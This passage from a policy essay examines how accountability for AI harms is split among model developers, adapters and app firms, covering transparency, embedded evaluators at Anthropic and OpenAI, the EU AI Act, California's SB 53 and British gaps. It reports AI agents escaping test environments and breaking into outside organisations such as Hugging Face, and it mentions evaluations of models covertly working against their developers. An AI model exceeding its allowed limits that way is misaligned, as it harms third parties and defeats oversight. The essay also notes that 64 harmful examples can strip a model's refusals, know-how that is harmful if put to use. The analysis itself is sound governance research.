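A developer's own chatbot may have protections that are missing when an app firm connects to the same model through an API. Developers publish advice on adding these protections, but Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many firms follow it, or how well. Nobody outside these firms can therefore say what share of homework apps have a working filter.

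### Family trees of open-weight models

For open-weight models, outsiders can reconstruct some of the later changes. People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and researchers can join these records into family trees. Benjamin Laufer and colleagues did this in 2025 for 1.86 million models and found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. Model cards, which describe a model's purpose, testing and limits, tended to become shorter and rely more on templates. A firm that downloads a model several generations down may therefore learn less about it than the first adapter learned about the original.

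A family tree's accuracy depends on the records behind it, and someone who has removed a model's refusals may not name the parent model. Comparing weights can sometimes identify the parent, but this requires access to both sets of weights, so an outsider can't check a model that a company offers only through an API. A family tree also doesn't show who uses a model or what harm it does.

### Reasons for silence

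Training data and methods are trade secrets, and a full description would help competitors. Privacy is a better reason to withhold information in the homework case, because the conversation that would explain a pupil's injury may also include things the pupil has told nobody else. Disclosure also takes work, and a small app firm may have nobody to write a transparency report. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which they attribute largely to effort.

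Liability can discourage a firm from looking for harm. If the app firm searches its logs for dangerous answers and finds 50, a lawyer for an injured pupil can later ask why it didn't act sooner. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect companies that share such data with researchers. The protection would have to be narrow, or a firm could share its data without fixing the problem.

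Of the reasons for secrecy, security is the hardest to dismiss. Criminals would presumably get past OpenAI's controls more easily if they had the rules and monitoring details that it gave government testers. Cryptographers solve a similar problem by assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. A filter has no such key, so its developer has to keep its weak points secret and find a way to fix them once they are public.

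Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing more, particularly about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra thinks companies' public claims about this risk are too vague to verify, so sending in auditors is premature. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a disaster but gain less than company staff from moving fast. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or just friendly to the company.

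Cotra accepts that some material has to stay private. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. A similar division would work for most safeguards. A developer has good reason to withhold the wording of its rules and any attack that still works. Miss rates, false alarm rates and test conditions are less useful to attackers, and the app firm needs them to choose its own filter. Anthropic has already published such figures for its classifiers.

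### Documents down the chain and reports back up

Documentation would let the adapter and deployer see the safety training and test results. The developer writes the first document and can leave out anything that no law or contract requires. Customers may have some influence over what it includes, since the three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The teaching-software firm also has to add its own page on what its fine-tuning changed.

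Even a detailed document can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found that the report relied on a staff survey that showed little about the level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". For the review, Anthropic shared non-public material that an ordinary customer would not have.

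Reports from deployers to the developer would fill the developer's cell for harm. They are useful because a single deployer may see too few cases to recognise a pattern. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations, a homework app with 200,000 conversations a month would see one about every five months and might treat it as a one-off. If 300 apps of that size reported their cases, the developer would receive about 60 a month and could look for a common cause.

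The app firm can block this by not reporting problems, and the developer can keep the reports from everyone else. A standard form could reduce the privacy problem by asking for the question, the answer and the model version, but not the pupil's name. But a report is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the Belfer Center found that companies seldom show they have acted even on specialist evaluators' findings. A homework company would probably have less influence than those evaluators.

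### Researchers' access to usage data

Access to conversation logs would let outside researchers see the use stage of the lifecycle. They now rely largely on old collections of chats, heavily summarised data and their own tests. Strauss and colleagues argue that wider access is becoming practical, because many firms already use standard software to record what their AI systems do and could share those records with researchers through a controlled service.

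The company holding the logs would still decide what to include. At the time of the study, Anthropic's Clio, a tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not the customers of businesses that used its API, so it would have missed the homework app's pupils. Companies that work with universities also often require researchers to get their approval before publishing, which amounts to a veto.

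Researchers can't fill the cell for harm from logs alone. Logs can show that a pupil asked how to make a gas and got an answer, but not whether the pupil tried it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the logs with records from hospitals or poison centres, and linking a child's chats to their medical records raises serious privacy objections.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside a developer and uses some of its internal systems. That access could fill several of the outside researcher's empty cells, especially those for safety training and unpublished test results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss risks that depend on a company's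 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic wants such evaluators to be independent, which means they can't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to the French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

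An assessment that METR began in August, before this programme, shows that inside access can reveal information that redaction hides from the public. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document was less certain and called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

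METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers of the public version can't check most of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. That is a real safety argument if those laboratories are less careful, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted text which purpose a given cut served.

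OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
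|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
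| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own six-week access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff matters because assessors can't ask for a file they don't know exists.

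Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve OpenAI before having any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them and whom the company hasn't approved. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee with bad news about a training run might reasonably stay silent. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the Nightingale researchers' concern that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

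OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the terms make OpenAI's control visible. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, and Transluce, which takes no payment for the work, will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will see evidence OpenAI has withheld from the public.

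These first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on training and internal use, so they change little in the last two columns of the table. None of the assessors is responsible for monitoring a model once it is in a homework app. If the injured pupil's parents complain, the app firm still decides whether to tell the developer.

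## Who answers when a control fails

If the injured pupil's parents sued, each of the three firms could blame the other two. People in AI policy often argue that a divided lifecycle creates accountability gaps, meaning harms that no single actor had the duty, knowledge and power to prevent. This argument fits some harms from open-weight models well, but it fits several of the best-known failures of 2026 badly because they happened inside a single company.

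### The problem of many hands

An organisation can answer for a harm only if it had a duty to prevent it, knew enough to foresee it and had the power to stop it. Across the lifecycle, different organisations hold the duty, the knowledge and the power, so there are some harms that no organisation can answer for.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. By the 1990s people had recognised computing as an especially troublesome case of this problem, according to *AI in your supply chain*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

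Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since changed. Several organisations, linked by flows of data, now produce, deploy and use a system, and its results come from all of them working together. Unlike people in one company, these organisations have no shared boss, only contracts with each other. According to a review in Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that somebody controls the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but often no single organisation can fairly be held to account for the result.

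The first step is sound as a claim about prevention, since a firm can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. It is weaker as a claim about blame, because an app firm that never reads its complaints is at fault for its own ignorance, and courts routinely ask what a firm should have known as well as what it knew. The step is weakest as a claim about compensation, because the law often makes people pay for harm they neither knew about nor directly caused, as when employers pay for their employees' negligence.

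The second step fits the homework case but not every case. OpenAI trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it also designed the test and ran the computers that were supposed to contain them. X and xAI had common owners when Grok was publicly generating images that undressed people. In both cases one group had the power to act and could have found out what it needed to know, so a divided lifecycle explains little. Haste, poor judgement or a weak duty to take care explains these failures better.

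The third step doesn't follow from the other two. In the homework case, each firm could have made the dangerous answer less likely, even though none could have ruled it out. The more likely failure is that each firm relied on the other two to do so.

Publishing a model's weights is a more convincing example of a true gap. Before publication, the developer can withhold them but may have no legal duty to do so. Afterwards, the developer, the hosting site and the police may all learn that someone is misusing the model, but none of them can recall the copies.

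### Making someone pay without finding the fault

A court can sometimes hold firms liable without deciding whose mistake mattered most. Under joint liability, an injured person can claim the whole sum from any of the responsible firms, which can then try to recover shares from the others. Strict liability makes a firm pay without proof that it was careless. The Jotwell review notes that the many-hands problem had already led people to argue for strict liability, and for enterprise liability, which holds a business as a whole liable for harm its activities cause.

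The EU has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If a defective component caused the harm, its maker can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The parents would still have to show that the app was defective, although the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

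Contracts can also set out in advance who pays. The app firm might promise to compensate the school and get a matching promise from the teaching-software firm, which might get one from the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that an application developer without such a promise has to cover the difference between what it owes its customers and what it can recover from its suppliers.

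Suppose a court orders the app firm to pay the family £500,000. The firm has £100,000 and no insurance, and its contract lets it recover at most a year's fees (£30,000) from the teaching-software firm. The family gets £130,000. If the court had also held the developer jointly liable, the family could have claimed the full £500,000 from the developer.

Joint liability helps only if the developer is liable in the first place. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on accidental harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that victims already have remedies through contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation. A business can't escape responsibility for false information merely because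 a chatbot produced it. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen.

It is easy to foresee a child asking about toxic gas, but much harder to foresee a failure that appears only when one firm's school exercises combine with another firm's instructions. The many-hands argument is about this second kind of harm. Because it is so hard to foresee, English law might leave the app firm to pay for it alone.

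Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this is the wrong result. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and money and are less able to see the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers.

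The Taskforce and the Committee disagree less than they seem to, because the Taskforce asked whether a judge could decide a case with existing law, while the Committee asked whether people get redress and whether the right company has a reason to prevent the harm. A legal system can give a clear answer in every case and still make a firm pay for harm it could have done very little to prevent.

Liability has two further limits. First, the firm that pays may not know which control to fix, so the same thing can happen to another pupil. Second, a company can't lose more than it owns, so if a £50 billion loss would bankrupt it, a possible loss of £500 billion gives it hardly more financial reason to take care. Harms that large therefore need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

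### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to set such rules along the whole chain. In general, the developer answers for the model and the firm that builds on it answers for the finished system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The Act calls the developer a "provider" of the model and would usually call the app firm a "provider" of an AI system. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the school.

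| Actor | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | All of these, and also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| Adapter | The developer's duties, limited to the adapter's own changes, and only if those changes are significant |
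| Firm that builds the product | Duties that depend on what the product is for, and making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which covers the leading models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describe the developers' duties in more detail.

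The second column gives some firms the knowledge they lack. If the developer tells the app firm how its model behaves with children, the app firm can choose a better filter. Incident reports should carry knowledge in the other direction, but the Act's definition of a "serious incident" refers only to AI systems, not to models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared, and never adapted the definition.

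A pupil's hospitalisation could meet that definition, which includes serious harm to a person's health. The developer must report serious incidents involving its model, but it may never hear about this one. The app firm knows about the complaint, but it may have no duty to report if its product is not in one of the Act's high-risk categories.

The many-hands problem can also arise within a company. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is meant to prevent this. Its eighth commitment requires a developer to define and assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code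 of Practice* (2026) found that the four-way division was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification, and it provides a checklist for it.

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

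The unit that exercises these strong powers has only 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

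The teaching-software firm's duties depend on how its changes affect the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that adapts a model takes on a provider's duties only if its modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted by PYMNTS).

Under the guidelines, regulators will judge each case separately but will generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This threshold applies only to outsiders who adapt a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says the guidelines treat the original developer's own fine-tuning as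 part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes.

Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the teaching-software firm's fine-tuning takes 10²¹. The share is

10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) = 1/30,000.

The threshold is a third of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁵. The firm would need 10,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach it.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than this. Hossain and colleagues found that 64 harmful examples were enough to corrupt a model with 70 billion parameters. If each example has 500 tokens and the attacker goes through them five times, the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the school fine-tuning. The threshold therefore applies to firms that have more or less built a new model, but to almost no one who strips safeguards from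 an existing one.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that an adapter should use a fallback threshold if it does not know how much computing the original training took and cannot estimate it. This threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Oddly, the firm in the example would face a stricter threshold if it knew nothing about the original training. The threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the true one, but still more than 3,000 times the computing the firm used for fine-tuning.

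There are good reasons for a high threshold. Thousands of small firms fine-tune models, mostly for harmless purposes, and treating each one as a provider would overwhelm both the firms and a unit of 36 people with paperwork. Computing is also easier to measure than a change in risk.

The written test is broader than the compute threshold, however. Anyone who removes every refusal from a leading model has arguably made a significant change to its systemic risk, and the Commission could say so without changing the presumption. A better presumption would depend on the effect of the change. If a standard test showed that a model refused 95% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5% afterwards, whoever fine-tuned it would have to justify the change, however little computing it took. The same test would also detect an accidental drop, and the teaching-software firm ought to run it anyway.

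### The planned EU investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first big cases may concern developers and accidents that happened before release. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

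The AI Office had asked for more because it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

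Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the question as whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, a passage the European Commission (2025) quoted when consulting on its guidelines. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover an unreleased model in an internal test until its developer puts it on the market.

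People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines support this argument because they treat development before and after release as one lifecycle. If a company later sold the model that escaped, or already sold a version of it, the Commission could argue that the duty to assess the model's risks also covered the test. That argument would be much weaker for an experimental model the company never meant to release.

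The Commission might also argue that a test stops being laboratory research once it reaches other people's systems. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a paper on medical AI, warns that the boundary between the laboratory and real use is blurred. But OpenAI and Anthropic never planned to test their agents on outside companies, and a rule written for deliberate trials may not apply to an escape.

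The exemption can produce strange results. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish a model alongside a paper, for example on Hugging Face, may fall within the Act. A university group could therefore have duties for a small model it had shared with colleagues, while a company whose unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face might have none. If the exemption covers such accidents, it leaves a gap in developers' duties at a stage when they have nearly all the knowledge and power.

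### Evidence first in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its duties on the developers of the largest models. They must write and publish their own rules for managing risk and disclose evidence about how those rules work. A developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law also bars retaliation against employees who report certain risks or breaches.

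As passed, California's SB 53 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the fine-tuning example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵, would be classed as having systemic risk under EU law but would not be covered by SB 53. SB 53 requires little of adapters or deployers, and reports of severe incidents would probably never include the poisoning of a single pupil.

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, reviewed the law's first year in *Trust but Verify* (2026), named for this approach. In it, Scott Singer and colleagues write that rules made too early may lock in bad policy, and rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

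Singer and colleagues think that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also disclose that one of the review's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are relevant when weighing the review's conclusions, but they don't prove that the conclusions were affected.

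A law that collects evidence does not itself compensate people who are harmed. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticised the expert report behind California's approach for leaving liability aside, and warned that courts might take from a few years to more than a decade to settle the question. The parents of an eleven-year-old pupil could wait until the child is an adult to learn who is liable.

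### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has no general law on the safety of leading AI models. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps. The ten gaps are sorted below by what an accountable actor needs, according to the argument from fragmentation.

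| What is missing | Gaps the Committee found |
|---|---|
| Duty | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk; controls on training and internal use; safety evidence before release; safeguards for irreversible releases; liability and redress |
| Knowledge | Legal powers to get access to models; independent checks of safety claims; mandatory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Power | Authority to restrict or halt a model's deployment |

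Half the gaps concern duties, and most of those would remain even if one company handled the whole lifecycle. For example, a firm that trains, adapts and sells its own model in Britain has no general obligation to produce safety evidence before release. The Committee's findings therefore support the complaint that no one is held responsible for some harms, but only partly support the claim that this happens because the lifecycle is split among companies.

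The missing authority in the last row may be the most important gap, because without that authority, more testing by the AI Security Institute would add knowledge without making anyone act on it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doubts that any one remedy would be enough. It proposes five that could work together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international agreement. The agreement is needed because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can regulate the homework app, but a general duty on developers is difficult to enforce against a firm in Hangzhou that has no British office and releases its model weights for free.

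### Several mistakes behind one attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. In October 2026 four researchers, including Stephen Casper and Max Kamachee, applied the idea to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that used AI. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is useful in a field with so little data.

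Blame is hard to assign when one attack has several institutional causes. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes the weights of a strong model without filtering the training data. A hosting site removes one altered version that will answer anything but leaves a similar one up. A government has been warned about the model but has never given any agency the power to delay a release. Terrorists then use one of the altered versions in an attack.

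Suppose the chance of the attack was 8%, and a better decision by any one of the three organisations would have halved it, whatever the other two did. One better decision would have cut the chance to 4%, two to 2% and all three to 1%. Each organisation can truthfully say that the attack might well have happened even if it had decided better, although the three decisions together made the attack eight times as likely.

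A court that asks whether the attack would have happened "but for" each organisation's mistake may find none of the three liable. A rule requiring each to take reasonable care would avoid this problem, and regulators could apply it before anyone was hurt. Current law, though, would treat the three very differently. The EU could investigate the developer if the developer offered the model there. The person who altered the model would be far below the one-third threshold, and victims rarely win damages from a government for failing to pass a law.

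### Developers, deployers or the cheapest place to prevent harm

Legislators who want to close these gaps must decide who should bear the main duty. The case for placing it on developers is much like the case for early controls. There are also few developers to supervise, and they have money and expertise. However, if a developer had to pay for every misuse, it might make its models refuse ordinary chemistry questions, or stop smaller firms from building on them. It would also have to answer for age checks and instructions it had never seen.

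A duty on deployers puts the decision with the firm that knows its users and can switch the product off quickly. This works well for a bank or a hospital, but less well for a small app firm that cannot change the model or negotiate its API contract. English law already partly imposes such a duty. A&O Shearman notes that an NHS trust could be liable for harm to a patient even when another company supplied the diagnostic tool.

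The remaining option is to place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this idea in work on accidents in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes something close to it. Who bears the duty can change with the number of firms involved. Suppose a developer could prevent most dangerous answers to children by spending £2 million on training, and each homework app could achieve the same for its own pupils with a £20,000 filter. If 50 apps use the model, the filters cost £1 million in total, so the apps should install them. If 300 use it, the filters cost £6 million, so the developer should do the training.

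The total cost of a control also has to include the harm it does. If the extra training made the model worse at chemistry for everyone, and that harm cost £5 million, the developer's fix would cost £7 million in total. The filters would then be cheaper for up to 350 apps.

The initial choice of who pays might matter little in a perfect market, because the app firms could pool their money and pay the developer to do the training. In practice, three hundred small firms would find that hard to organise, and the pupils who bear the risk are not party to any of the contracts. A larger problem is that a judge would need to know each control's cost, miss rate and effect on honest users, and companies publish very little of this.

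Legislators could get most of the benefit by presuming, for each kind of harm, that a particular firm is responsible unless it shows that another was better placed to prevent the harm. Developers would answer for weapons knowledge and for the decision to publish weights, since nobody can undo either later. App firms would answer for checking ages, supervising children and passing on complaints. A firm that fine-tuned a model would answer for any safeguard this removed, even by accident. In the parents' case, the court would first put the pupil's question to both the developer's original model and the adapted one. If only the adapted model gave the recipe, the teaching-software firm would have to explain why it had not run the same test.
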